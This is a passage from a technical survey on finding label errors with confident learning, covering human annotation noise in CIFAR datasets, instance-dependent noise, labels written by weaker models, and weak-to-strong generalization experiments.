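Wei and colleagues, who collected CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, concluded that human annotators' errors depend on the individual image. Most earlier work assumed class-conditional errors, which depend only on the image's true class. They also found that human errors make learning harder than artificially added errors at the same rate.

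CIFAR-10H has 51 votes per image, which show how hard people find each one, and the data suggest that wrong labels are concentrated on the hard images. Li and colleagues found that images for which fewer than 90% of the annotators chose the true class had 62% of the wrong labels but only 10% of the right ones. Since 5.2% of the checked labels were wrong, this implies an error rate of about 25% on these images and 2% on the others.

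Chance alone would produce a little of this pattern, because each label is one of the votes that sort the images into the two groups. If every image had the same 5.2% chance of a wrong label, about 12% of the wrong labels would fall on images below the 90% mark. Differences between classes could add more, but they would explain the whole pattern only if roughly one class in ten had an error rate near 25% and the rest had one near 2%. That seems unlikely in a dataset with several pairs of similar classes, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks.

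The errors depend on the class too. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into superclasses of five, such as five kinds of tree, and 35% of the wrong labels in CIFAR-100N are for another class in the correct superclass. If annotators picked wrong classes at random, the share would be 4%. This pattern is consistent with confident learning's class-conditional assumption.

### What noisy labels can't reveal

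For input-dependent noise, every example x has its own transition matrix T(x), with entries

p(given = i | true = j, x).

*Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) notes that modeling label noise across K classes requires K² constants if the noise is class-conditional and K² functions of the image if it is input-dependent. Confident learning estimates only the constants, which here are averages over all the images in a class.

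Two groups of annotators whose errors both depend on the image can have the same averages, as the careless annotator and the careful one did. The table describes 1,000 invented cat images and two such groups, each of which labels 20% of the cats as dogs.

| Cats | Images | Labelled dog by group 1 | Labelled dog by group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 800 | 120 (15%) | 40 (5%) |
| Curled up | 200 | 80 (40%) | 160 (80%) |
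| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |

Suppose the collection also contains 1,000 dogs, all correctly labelled, and a model learns perfectly how each group labels images. Both groups make 200 errors and have the same average transition matrix. With group 1's labels, the model gives curled-up cats a higher probability for cat than for dog, so the disagreement test catches all 200 errors. With group 2's labels, the model predicts dog for curled-up cats, so the test catches only the 40 mislabelled standing cats and wrongly flags the 40 correctly labelled curled-up cats.

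The class thresholds change these results. In both cases the curled-up cats reach neither threshold, so the confident joint leaves them out. After rescaling, it estimates 129 errors for group 1 and 46 for group 2. Both estimates are too low, by amounts that can't be determined from the average matrix alone.

A deeper problem would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose that in some group of look-alike images, 80% are labeled dog and 20% cat. They could all be cats that annotators mislabel 80% of the time, or all dogs that annotators mislabel 20% of the time. Or 80% could be dogs and 20% cats, all labeled correctly. If the transition matrix T(x) can differ from image to image, all three explanations fit the labels equally well. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, therefore call T(x) *unidentifiable*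 without further assumptions.

Assuming class-conditional noise avoids much of this ambiguity because a single matrix has to fit every image, and researchers still make this assumption. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) assumes that one matrix applies to all images and that each label is more likely for images in its own class than for images in any other class. It cites evidence that the class-conditional assumption works in practice even when the noise varies between images.

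Others have kept T(x) but restricted it. Cheng and colleagues assume that similar images have similar matrices. *Part-dependent Label Noise* (2020) builds each image's matrix as a weighted combination of a few matrices for parts of images. It learns these from *anchor points*, examples that certainly belong to a known class, because their labels show how often annotators get that class wrong. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) splits the image into a part that determines the true class and a part that contributes to the errors, and proves that a causal version of the matrix is identifiable if a method can recover the second part. All of these assumptions are about unobserved quantities, so the noisy labels alone can't confirm them.

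Several independent labels for the same image help more. *InstanT* (2023) and *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) both build on work by Liu and colleagues, who used Kruskal's theorem about combining several informative observations to derive conditions for identifiability. The look-alike images show why this works. If four-fifths of them are dogs and every label is correct, three annotators will always agree on an image. If they are all cats that annotators mislabel 80% of the time, three independent annotators will agree on only about half of them. But distinguishing cats with 80% wrong labels from dogs with 20% wrong labels requires assuming that annotators are right more often than not, however many labels each image has.

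### Results on human labels

Li and colleagues ran the Cleanlab package on all three datasets, again with the small vision transformer ViT-S and four-fold cross-validation. Each of the four models trained on three-quarters of the data for ten passes. The table covers only the 5,000 images in each dataset on which they also tested their own method, so the true error rates differ slightly from those of the full datasets. The recall values are calculated from the other columns.

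AUC measures how well self-confidence ranks the labels. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has lower self-confidence than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Labels | True error rate | Estimated rate | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, one annotation | 5.2% | 4.1% | 83% | 66% | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 8.3% | 5.8% | 92% | 64% | 0.989 |
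| CIFAR-10N, one annotation | 16.5% | 14.4% | 94% | 82% | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 39.4% | 34.3% | 93% | 81% | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 34.7% | 84% | 70% | 0.925 |

The method does well here even though its central assumption is false. The ranking is close to perfect on the CIFAR-10 images, and most flags are correct. The estimated error rate is too low in every row, as it was for both groups of annotators in the cat example. A user who trusted that estimate would miss about a sixth of the errors in CIFAR-100N and almost a third of those in the aggregate labels.

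False alarms also brought the estimate for CIFAR-100N closer to the true error rate, since about 16% of the flagged labels were right. When Li and colleagues ran the method on the original CIFAR-100 labels, which they counted as entirely correct, it flagged 4.6% of them. Some of those may be real errors, but false alarms were common on CIFAR-100's test set too.

The comparison comes from a preliminary version of a paper, dated November 2026, that proposes a competing method. That method uses a single trained model and takes 14 seconds for 5,000 images. Confident learning needed four more training runs, which took about 23 minutes on one graphics card. Across 11 sets of noisy labels, including planted errors and labels from the web, confident learning had a slightly higher average AUC (0.969 against 0.958), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Confident learning's flags were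 less precise on all 11 sets, with an average precision of 85% against 94%.

On the human labels, however, confident learning had the higher AUC in all five rows of the table and a closer estimate of the error rate. Removing the labels it flagged and retraining also led to better models each time. For CIFAR-100N, test accuracy rose from 68.9% to 78.9%, compared with 75.7% after removing the labels flagged by the competing method. These results come from researchers promoting the competing method, who had little reason to exaggerate them, but nobody has yet repeated them independently.

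### Predictions from a model that has fitted its labels

Li and colleagues also show the problem with using a model to check the labels it was trained on. They trained ViT-S for 40 passes, well past its peak test accuracy, and recorded how often its predictions disagreed with the training labels.

| Labels | True error rate | Disagreement after 2 passes | Disagreement after 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
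| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, one annotation | 16.5% | 17.7% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 39.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 42.0% | 0.0% |

By the end of training, the model's predictions matched 99% to 100% of the wrong labels. On the worst version of CIFAR-10N and on CIFAR-100N, looking for disagreement between the predictions and the given labels flagged at most 1% of the wrong ones. Anyone who checked a dataset this way would conclude that it had almost no errors. Out-of-sample predictions are meant to avoid this memorization.

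The column for two passes complicates the argument for held-out predictions. The model had by then trained on every image it was judging, yet its disagreements with the labels gave a better estimate of the error rate than confident learning did. Ranking the labels by loss gave an AUC of 0.980 on the worst labels and 0.932 on CIFAR-100N, slightly above confident learning's 0.967 and 0.925. Since loss and self-confidence rank labels identically, a short training run on all the data did at least as well here as four training runs with held-out images.

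It is hard to know when to stop training. After two passes over CIFAR-10H, which has only 10,000 images to train on, the model hadn't yet learnt the classes, so its predictions still differed from 27% of the labels when only 5.2% were wrong.

Out-of-sample predictions require held-out images that resemble the training images. Li and colleagues added strong visual noise to held-out CIFAR-10 images without changing any labels. This made confident learning overestimate the training set's error rate by up to 10 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, the noise raised its estimates by 5 to 29 points.

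### A benchmark with and without held-out predictions

In their 2025 benchmark, Pickler and colleagues tested whether held-out predictions are necessary. They ran several detection methods twice, once with predictions from one model trained on all the data (*in-sample*) and once with predictions from cross-validation. They used accuracy on a separate validation set with noisy labels to decide how long to train, so training normally stopped before the in-sample models had memorized much. As in their experiments with planted errors, every method flagged as many labels as there were errors. The table gives the percentage of errors missed in CIFAR-10N. The *margin* is the model's raw score for the given label minus its highest raw score for any other label.

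| Method | Aggregate, in-sample | Aggregate, held-out | Worst, in-sample | Worst, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 38.0 | 29.5 | 15.9 | 16.9 |
| Off-diagonal counts | 80.4 | 52.5 | 34.5 | 27.8 |
| Pruning by class | 76.5 | 37.4 | 24.0 | 16.5 |
| Pruning by noise rate | 77.0 | 41.6 | 27.1 | 20.5 |
| Margin at the end of training | 33.4 | 29.9 | 15.0 | 15.7 |
| Margin averaged over training | 23.9 | 25.7 | 13.1 | 14.9 |

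Held-out predictions helped all three methods that use the confident joint on both versions of CIFAR-10N, and they helped the off-diagonal counts on all ten sets of image labels in the benchmark. For these methods, Pickler and colleagues are therefore too sweeping when they conclude that held-out predictions don't consistently improve detection and that cross-validation is generally not worth the extra computation. The class thresholds probably explain the improvement. Training on an image raises the probability of its given label, which raises the average self-confidence and therefore the thresholds. A mislabelled image is then less likely to reach the threshold for its true class.

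The averaged margin, which uses no thresholds, instead missed fewer errors with in-sample predictions than with held-out ones on all ten sets of image labels. It also missed fewer than any variant of confident learning on CIFAR-10N. Pickler and colleagues suggest two reasons why holding images out can worsen results. Each model in cross-validation trains on less data, so it may be weaker. The models may also differ in how confident they are, which would make their scores hard to compare in a single ranking.

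Memorization did occur on three of the benchmark's seven tabular datasets. On one of them, a dataset of human activities, disagreement missed 57% of the planted errors with in-sample predictions and 26% with held-out ones. The averaged margin missed 8% with in-sample predictions and 15% with held-out ones. Averaging over all of training evidently preserved enough of the early predictions to find most of the errors.

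The two papers are therefore compatible. A model's predictions can be used to check its own training labels if training stops early or the predictions are recorded throughout training. Once a model has been trained to the end, comparing its predictions with those labels no longer works, and finding errors requires cross-validation or a method that uses more than the predictions. Even Pickler and colleagues needed held-out labels to decide when to stop training.

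Even with cross-validation, the checking model learns from other images' wrong labels. Pellegrino and colleagues reduced this effect by changing how the model trains. In one version, training after the first pass skips any image whose given label gets a very low probability. Combined with confident learning, this version detected errors better than ordinary training did on all three CIFAR-N label sets they tried.

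### Why the method works when its assumption is false

A held-out prediction for an image depends on the labels of similar images. A model can learn that annotators often mistake curled-up cats for dogs, but it can't predict from the picture which cats got a careless annotator. As long as most similar cats are labeled cat, the model predicts cat, which disagrees with a label of dog. Predictions can therefore disagree with wrong labels even when some cats are more likely than others to be mislabeled, provided the true class remains the most common label for each kind of image.

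People's votes on CIFAR-10 images nearly always meet this condition. Guo found that the most common vote differed from the original label for only 0.8% of the test images. Even on the harder images in CIFAR-10H, where about a quarter of the labels are wrong, most annotators usually choose the true class.

The error rates of CIFAR-10N also show how the mistakes are scattered across images. If the other two annotations are about as accurate as the first, an image has 3 × 0.172 ≈ 0.52 wrong labels on average. Since 40.2% of the images have at least one wrong label, those images average about 1.3 wrong labels each. At least seven in ten of them must therefore have just one wrong label out of three.

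Confident learning found 82% of the errors in single human annotations, with a precision of 94%, even though these errors violate the class-conditional assumption. It did worse on the planted errors that moved 40% of the labels in some classes to a similar class, finding 67% of them with a precision of 77%, although they satisfied the assumption. The results seem to depend less on whether the error rate is constant within a class than on how much more common the correct label is than the next most common label among similar images.

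Input-dependent errors can still make confident learning underestimate label noise. When annotators disagree about an image, even a perfect model gives the true class only a modest probability, which may not reach the class threshold. The rescaling step then treats that image like the easier ones in its row, where errors are rarer. This would explain the low estimates on all five sets of human labels, although weaknesses in the models may also have contributed.

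Majority voting removes most mistakes that only one annotator made and keeps those that two or three made together. It roughly halved the error rate of CIFAR-10N, but confident learning found only 64% of the remaining errors, compared with 82% for single annotations. The AUC hardly changed, so the shared errors still ranked as suspicious even though a smaller share was flagged. If all the labels come from one source that makes the same mistake on every similar image, there are no other annotators to outvote it.

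## Labels written by a weaker model

A model that writes labels tends to repeat its mistakes. If it labels one sarcastic review as positive, it will probably label the next one the same way, and a checking model trained on those labels can learn the mistake as if it were part of the task.

### When the label is a function of the input

Let f(x) be the label that a weak supervisor gives to example x. If the supervisor always outputs its most probable class, the same input always gets the same label, so

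p(given = i | x) = 1 if f(x) = i, and 0 otherwise.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that a deterministic supervisor rules out class-conditional noise. Under class-conditional noise, every member of a class has the same probability of being mislabeled. A deterministic supervisor mislabels each input with probability 0 or 1, so it would have to get either all the negative reviews right or all of them wrong. Its errors are an extreme case of input-dependent noise, in which every entry of the transition matrix T(x) is 0 or 1.

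If the checking model learns f perfectly, it gives every example a probability of 1 for its given label. All the class thresholds are then 1, every example is counted on the diagonal of the confident joint, and the estimated error rate is zero, whether the supervisor is wrong about 1% of the examples or 40%. Self-confidence is also 1 for every label, right or wrong, so ranking by it is no better than chance.

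No real model learns f perfectly, but the estimated error rate tends to zero as a model gets closer to it.

### A worked example with sarcastic reviews

Suppose a weaker model labels 1,000 product reviews, of which 500 are positive and 500 are negative. The model reads sarcasm literally, so it labels all 100 sarcastic negative reviews positive. A fault also flips 25 labels at random among the other 400 negative reviews and 25 among the positive ones. Confident learning handles random errors like these 50 well.

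| Reviews | Number | Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 500 | 475 | 25 | 25 |
| Negative, plain | 400 | 25 | 375 | 25 |
| Negative, sarcastic | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 150 |

The true error rate is 15%. A *sarcasm-aware* checking model distinguishes all three groups and learns how often each group gets each label. A *sarcasm-blind* model can't tell sarcastic reviews from plain negative ones, perhaps because it relies on mentions of refunds and broken parts instead of tone, so it learns a single rate for all 500 negative reviews, 125 of which are labeled positive.

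| | Sarcasm-aware | Sarcasm-blind |
|---|---|---|
| p(positive) for a positive review | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| p(negative) for a plain negative review | 0.9375 | 0.75 |
| p(negative) for a sarcastic review | 0 | 0.75 |
| Threshold for positive | 0.921 | 0.804 |
| Threshold for negative | 0.882 | 0.706 |
| Scattered errors found | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Sarcastic errors found | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Estimated error rate | 5% | 15% |

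For the sarcasm-aware model, the usual averages give thresholds of (475 × 0.95 + 25 × 0.0625 + 100 × 1)/600 = 0.921 for positive and (375 × 0.9375 + 25 × 0.05)/400 = 0.882 for negative. Positive and plain negative reviews reach the threshold of their true class, so the model finds all 50 scattered errors. The sarcastic reviews have a probability of 1 for positive, so the confident joint counts them as correctly labelled.

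With the sarcasm-blind model, every negative review has a probability of 0.75 for negative and reaches the threshold of 0.706. The 100 sarcastic reviews labelled positive are therefore counted in the right off-diagonal cell.

Precision is 100% with either model, but recall with the sarcasm-aware model is only 33%. Someone who reviewed the 50 labels flagged with that model would find every one wrong and might conclude that the method was working well. Removing the flagged reviews still leaves 100 wrong labels among the remaining 950, and a student model would learn from all 100 to treat sarcasm as praise.

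### Why a better model can find fewer errors

The sarcasm-aware model's most probable class matches 95% of the given labels, compared with 85% for the sarcasm-blind model. An engineer who chose a checking model by the usual measure, accuracy on held-out given labels, would therefore pick the sarcasm-aware model, which misses two-thirds of the errors. Measured against the true labels, the sarcasm-aware model is 90% accurate and the sarcasm-blind model is 100% accurate, but the engineer doesn't have the true labels.

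Theorem 1 helps explain this result. It requires ideal predictions, which are the same for every member of a class and equal to the entries of the noise transition matrix. A quarter of the negative reviews are labeled positive, so the ideal prediction for any negative review is 0.75 negative and 0.25 positive, which is exactly what the sarcasm-blind model predicts. The errors depend on sarcasm and so aren't class-conditional, but the method still succeeds because the model ignores sarcasm.

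A less capable checking model doesn't always find more label errors, however. Suppose a third model takes sarcasm literally, as the supervisor does, and groups the sarcastic reviews with the positive ones. Of the 600 reviews in that group, 575 are labelled positive, so the model gives them all a probability of 0.958 for positive. Like the sarcasm-aware model, it finds the 50 scattered errors but none of the sarcastic ones. Recall therefore depends on whether the checking model groups the mislabelled examples with correctly labelled members of their true class. It won't do so if it learns the supervisor's mistakes as a separate pattern or makes the same mistakes itself.

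Even partial recognition of sarcasm can make the confident joint miss the errors. Suppose a model gives sarcastic reviews a probability of 0.40 for positive and plain negative ones about 0.21, which keeps the average over all negative reviews at 0.25. Negative is still more probable for all of them, so simple disagreement finds all 150 errors. But the thresholds are now 0.828 for positive and 0.741 for negative, and the sarcastic reviews reach neither, since their probability for negative is only 0.60. The confident joint leaves them out, and the rescaled table gives an error rate of 5.5%. If the average stays at 0.25, the sarcastic reviews drop out once their probability for positive exceeds about 0.29.

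The choice of checking model can also matter a lot in practice. On a test set of scanned documents, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports confident-learning estimates of the label error rate ranging from 2.0% to 6.0% across eleven models, while a review found a rate of 11.8%.

### Sampled labels

A supervisor can also sample labels from its predicted probabilities. Similar examples then get different labels, which looks more like the scattered noise that confident learning can detect.

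Suppose the supervisor gives every sarcastic review a probability of 0.90 for positive. Sampling labels from these probabilities produces about 90 wrong labels and 10 right ones. A checking model that learns the same probabilities predicts positive for all 100 reviews, so flagging the labels that disagree with its predictions misses the 90 wrong labels and catches the 10 right ones. With the rest of the example unchanged, the threshold for positive is 0.905, so the confident joint leaves out all 100 reviews.

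If the supervisor instead gives sarcastic reviews only a 0.40 probability of being positive, sampling produces about 40 wrong labels, and disagreement flags them all. But a supervisor that always output its more probable class would have labelled these reviews correctly. When a checking model has learnt the supervisor's probabilities, simple disagreement can at best undo the sampling, so it can't reveal errors where the supervisor gives the wrong class the higher probability.

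### What cross-validation changes

As with the Shibas, cross-validation removes only the influence of a review's own label. With four folds, each checking model trains on about 75 of the 100 sarcastic reviews, all labelled positive, so it predicts positive for the other 25.

More data can make systematic errors harder to find, because each kind of mistake has more examples for a model to learn from. If the collection contained only four sarcastic reviews, each model would train on about three of them, which may be too few to learn the mistake. It might then classify the held-out review as negative, which would reveal the error.

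Splitting the data differently can help when the labels come from several known sources. Sedova and Roth (2022), in *ULF*, studied labels written by simple rules, which are also functions of the input. One rule labels any YouTube comment containing the word "my" as spam. It catches "check out my channel" but mislabels a comment from a parent whose daughter likes the songs. Random folds leave this rule's mistakes in every training set. Sedova and Roth instead held out all the comments matched by a rule, so the checking model couldn't train on that rule's labels. In another version, they held out comments according to the exact combination of rules that matched them.

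They used logistic regression on weighted word counts as the checking model, removed suspect labels by pruning by noise rate, and trained a classifier on the rest. The table gives accuracy for YouTube spam and question types, and F1 for the other two datasets. The task in the "marriages" column is to decide whether a sentence describes two people as spouses.

| Training labels | YouTube spam | Marriages | Question types | SMS spam |
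|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the rules | 90.7 | 24.0 | 57.6 | 90.8 |
| Confident learning, random folds | 86.9 | 44.4 | 55.8 | 86.0 |
| Confident learning, folds by rule | 87.2 | 44.4 | 58.9 | 86.6 |
| Confident learning, folds by combination | 88.3 | 44.6 | 56.4 | 85.1 |

With random folds, confident learning gave a worse classifier than the unfiltered labels on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, marriages, it gave a gain of 20 points. Splitting by rule raised the average over the four datasets only from 68.3 to 69.3, with a clear gain only on question types. Sedova and Roth don't report how many wrong labels each version found, so we can't tell whether splitting by rule exposed more of the rules' mistakes.

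Their own method, ULF, makes better use of the rules. It uses the same class thresholds as confident learning, but the rows of its table are rules instead of given labels. For the rule that matches comments containing "my", the table shows how many of those comments the model confidently classifies as spam and how many as legitimate. ULF uses these counts to weaken the link between the word and the spam label, and then relabels the comments. With folds split by combination of rules, it reached 94.6% on YouTube spam, slightly above the 94.0% from manual labels, but it scored below the majority vote on SMS spam.

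This approach depends on knowing which rule produced each label. If one language model wrote all the labels, there are no separate rules to hold out.

### The weak-to-strong experiments

The best-known experiments on training with a weaker model's labels come from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise future models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they had small models supervise large ones. They trained a small model on true labels, let it label new examples, and trained a strong student on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on true labels, which gives its *strong ceiling*. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

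(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

The fraction of the performance gap recovered is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would with true labels. In one experiment on ImageNet, the supervisor was AlexNet, with an accuracy of 56.6%. A vision transformer reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels, so it recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or about 42% of the gap.

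The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share ranged from almost zero with the smallest supervisors to over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, it was usually about 10%. Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, so they can't have copied all their supervisors' mistakes.

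In Burns and colleagues' experiments, a student model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and then predicts the labels of new examples, as a checking model would. The recall of the simple disagreement test is the share of the supervisor's mistakes on which the student disagrees. The experiments didn't test confident learning itself.

Students trained in the ordinary way often had a rate of agreement with the supervisor noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, disagreement flags 20% of the labels, though 30% are wrong. The student must have copied at least a third of the mistakes to reach 80%, even if it agreed with every correct label. As in the sarcasm example, the estimated error rate is too low.

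However, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. On this evidence, a more capable checking model would have higher recall, the opposite of the result with the sarcastic reviews. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not easily fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when training data is limited. With unlimited data, Burns and colleagues would expect a student to imitate its supervisor perfectly. The sarcasm example assumes a model that has fully learnt how its supervisor labels, which these students hadn't.

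More training brought students closer to that limit. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but identifying that moment requires true labels.

Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a second term to the training loss:

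(1 − α) × loss against the weak label + α × loss against the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1.

The second term rewards the student for being confident even when it contradicts the supervisor. Adding this term raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. In a few cases, the student agreed with the true labels more often than with its weak training labels. Because these tasks have two classes, the student must have contradicted more than half of its supervisor's mistakes in those cases. A checking model trained this way might therefore find systematic errors that a model trained the ordinary way would miss. On some datasets, however, the extra term did little or lowered accuracy.

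### When a student can't copy its teacher

Lang and colleagues offer a theory of why students correct some of their supervisor's mistakes and copy others. A student that gives similar inputs the same label can't copy a mistake without also getting similar examples wrong. If the supervisor labelled enough of those examples correctly, copying the mistake increases the student's training error.

Suppose the supervisor mislabels 100 sarcastic reviews as positive and correctly labels 400 plain negative reviews, but 150 of the plain reviews are so similar to the sarcastic ones that the student must give both groups the same label. Labeling all 250 positive would contradict 150 of the supervisor's labels, while labeling them all negative would contradict only 100. Training the student to match the weak labels therefore leads it to correct the supervisor. If only 60 plain reviews were that similar,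 labeling both groups positive would contradict fewer labels, and the student would learn that sarcastic reviews are positive.

The formal condition is called *expansion*. For one true class, let A be the examples that the supervisor labels correctly and B those that it labels wrongly. Let N(U) be the neighbours of a set of examples U, such as all their fluent paraphrases. The data satisfy (c, q)-expansion if every subset U of B that contains more than a share q of B also satisfies

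P(N(U) | A) > c × P(U | B).

In other words, any sufficiently large group of mistakes must have enough neighbours among the correctly labelled examples. In the example, the neighbours of the 100 sarcastic reviews make up 150/400 = 37.5% of A. The student is penalised less for correcting the mistakes than for copying them if this share is above 100/400 = 25%. Lang and colleagues assume that the supervisor is right about more than half of each class. Their theory requires the student to give the same label to most neighbours on average, while several earlier theories require this for all neighbours.

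The same condition explains when a checking model can expose a supervisor's errors. For the sarcasm-blind model, every plain negative review is a neighbour of every sarcastic one. The sarcasm-aware model separates the two groups, so the mislabelled reviews have no correctly labelled neighbours, and the model can fit the wrong labels without fitting the correct ones any worse.

Lang and colleagues also give an example in which the simpler model copies the errors. The supervisor uses two rules, labelling any text that contains "incredible" positive and any text that contains "horrible" negative. A student whose only input is which words occur can put all its weight on these two words and reproduce every weak label. If used to check the labels, it would find no errors, even with cross-validation, because both words occur in every fold. A simple classifier built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained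 model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, is more accurate than the rules it learns from, so it must disagree with some of their wrong labels. A user therefore can't judge from a model's size or general ability whether it will find a particular supervisor's errors.

Lang and colleagues prove that a finite sample can be enough to check for expansion. But expansion is defined in terms of which labels are wrong, so someone with only the weak labels can't check it directly.

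### A test on labels from GPT-3.5

No published experiment seems to have run confident learning on labels from a weak-to-strong setup and reported its recall. The closest test is *NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024), which compares several sources of labels for a different task. The task is to mark names in 5,885 English news sentences and classify them as persons, locations, organizations or miscellaneous. GPT-3.5 labelled each sentence after seeing one worked example. Other labels for the same sentences came from experts, crowd workers, knowledge bases, and a combination of rules and other models.

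To apply confident learning, Merdjanovska and colleagues computed predictions by three-fold cross-validation with a large pretrained language model. They discarded every sentence suspected of having a wrong or missing name and trained the same kind of model on the rest. The table gives F1 scores on a carefully corrected test set. The last column gives the scores from training only on sentences with no wrong labels, which requires knowing the true labels. The error rate is 100 minus the F1 score of the labels themselves.

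| Source of labels | Error rate | No filtering | Confident learning | Error-free sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| Crowd workers, best answer given | 15.3% | 86.7 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 70.0 | 86.0 |
| Knowledge bases | 31.3% | 70.8 | 71.4 | 83.1 |
| Rules and other models | 40.4% | 65.9 | 65.8 | 81.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 61.8 | 75.7 |

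Confident learning was not useful for the GPT-3.5 labels. The score fell by 0.8 points, while a perfect filter would have raised it by 13. In a German version of the test, where 54% of the labels were wrong, the score rose from 57.9 to 58.0, while a perfect filter would have raised it to 82.7.

This is only weak evidence that the method was ineffective because a model's mistakes are consistent, since it was just as ineffective on the crowd workers' labels. Part of the reason may be that a single suspect name removes a whole sentence. Merdjanovska and colleagues don't report how many wrong labels the method flagged, so low recall and a high rate of false alarms are both possible explanations.

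The errors may also have violated the column condition of Theorem 1, which requires that examples of each class get the right label more often than any particular wrong one. The model trained on unfiltered GPT-3.5 labels found 98% of the persons in the test set but only 12% of the miscellaneous names. If GPT-3.5 was similarly bad at labelling miscellaneous names, it probably gave them some wrong label more often than the right one.

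Another experiment in *NoiseBench* tests the class-conditional assumption more directly. For each source, Merdjanovska and colleagues measured how often words of each class got each label, then planted random errors in the correct labels at the same rates. The real and planted errors therefore had almost the same noise transition matrix. For GPT-3.5, models scored 68.6 when trained with the planted errors and 62.6 when trained with the real ones, the largest gap for any source. The planted errors led to lower scores than the real ones only for the labels from rules and other models.

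The model also learned the real errors more easily. Its predictions on the training sentences matched the noisy labels better than the correct ones from the start, whereas with planted errors they at first matched the correct labels better. Stopping training at the best moment, chosen using the true test labels, improved the score for GPT-3.5 labels by only one point. On the human labels for CIFAR images, by contrast, how often a model's early predictions differed from its training labels gave a good estimate of the error rate.

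### Filters that use other signals

Several methods for weak-to-strong training filter out labels on which the supervisor is uncertain or inconsistent, rather than labels that a checking model disputes. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not once accuracy reached around 70% to 80%. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, asked the supervisor each question several times, varying the wording or the order of the answers, and kept the half of the questions with the most consistent answers. With the same amount of training data, this raised the score of Llama 3 8B trained on Llama 2 7B's labels from 60.5% to 80.4% on questions about ethics, but only from 44.8% to 47.1% on a broad test of knowledge.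 Such filters miss errors that the supervisor makes consistently, such as always labeling sarcasm as praise.

Filtering by consistency also removes difficult examples. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers from the supervisor to each mathematics question and kept the questions with the most consistent answers. Stricter filtering made the labels more accurate, but it lowered the average difficulty of the questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale and cut the share of counting and probability questions from 10.8% to 4.3%. For Llama 3 70B, supervised by an 8B model, filtering increased accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 18.2% to 34.0%. Accuracy rose to 35.2% when the improved student answered the discarded questions and its most consistent answers were added to the training set.

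Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network, called a *trust function*, to predict from the supervisor's last hidden layer whether its answer was correct. They trained it on questions with known answers, then applied it to other benchmarks and kept the labels with the highest scores. A trust function can in principle flag an error that the supervisor makes every time, because it uses signs that accompanied the supervisor's past mistakes, whereas confident learning finds labels that don't fit the pattern of the other labels. On multiple-choice questions, 98% of the labels that the trust function kept from one supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B, were correct. With a different supervisor, OLMo2-1B, the student OLMo2-13B scored 80.9% after training on the kept labels. It scored 74.7% with randomly chosen weak labels, 75.1% with those about which the supervisor was most confident, and 81.2%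 with true labels. Unlike confident learning, a trust function needs verified answers for training. These can come from a different benchmark, but the predictions became less reliable when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

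## Independent predictions and small trusted samples

A checking model trained on a weaker model's labels can learn the weaker model's mistakes, even with cross-validation. One remedy is to use predictions from models that never trained on the suspect labels. For instance, a sentiment model trained on labels from people who recognize sarcasm would probably predict "negative" for the 100 sarcastic reviews labelled positive. Another remedy is to have people verify a small random sample of the labels, which gives an estimate of the error rate without relying on a model to detect the errors.

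### Flagging a label when two models disagree with it

In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) flag a label only if neither of two models gives it the highest probability. The models don't have to agree on an alternative.

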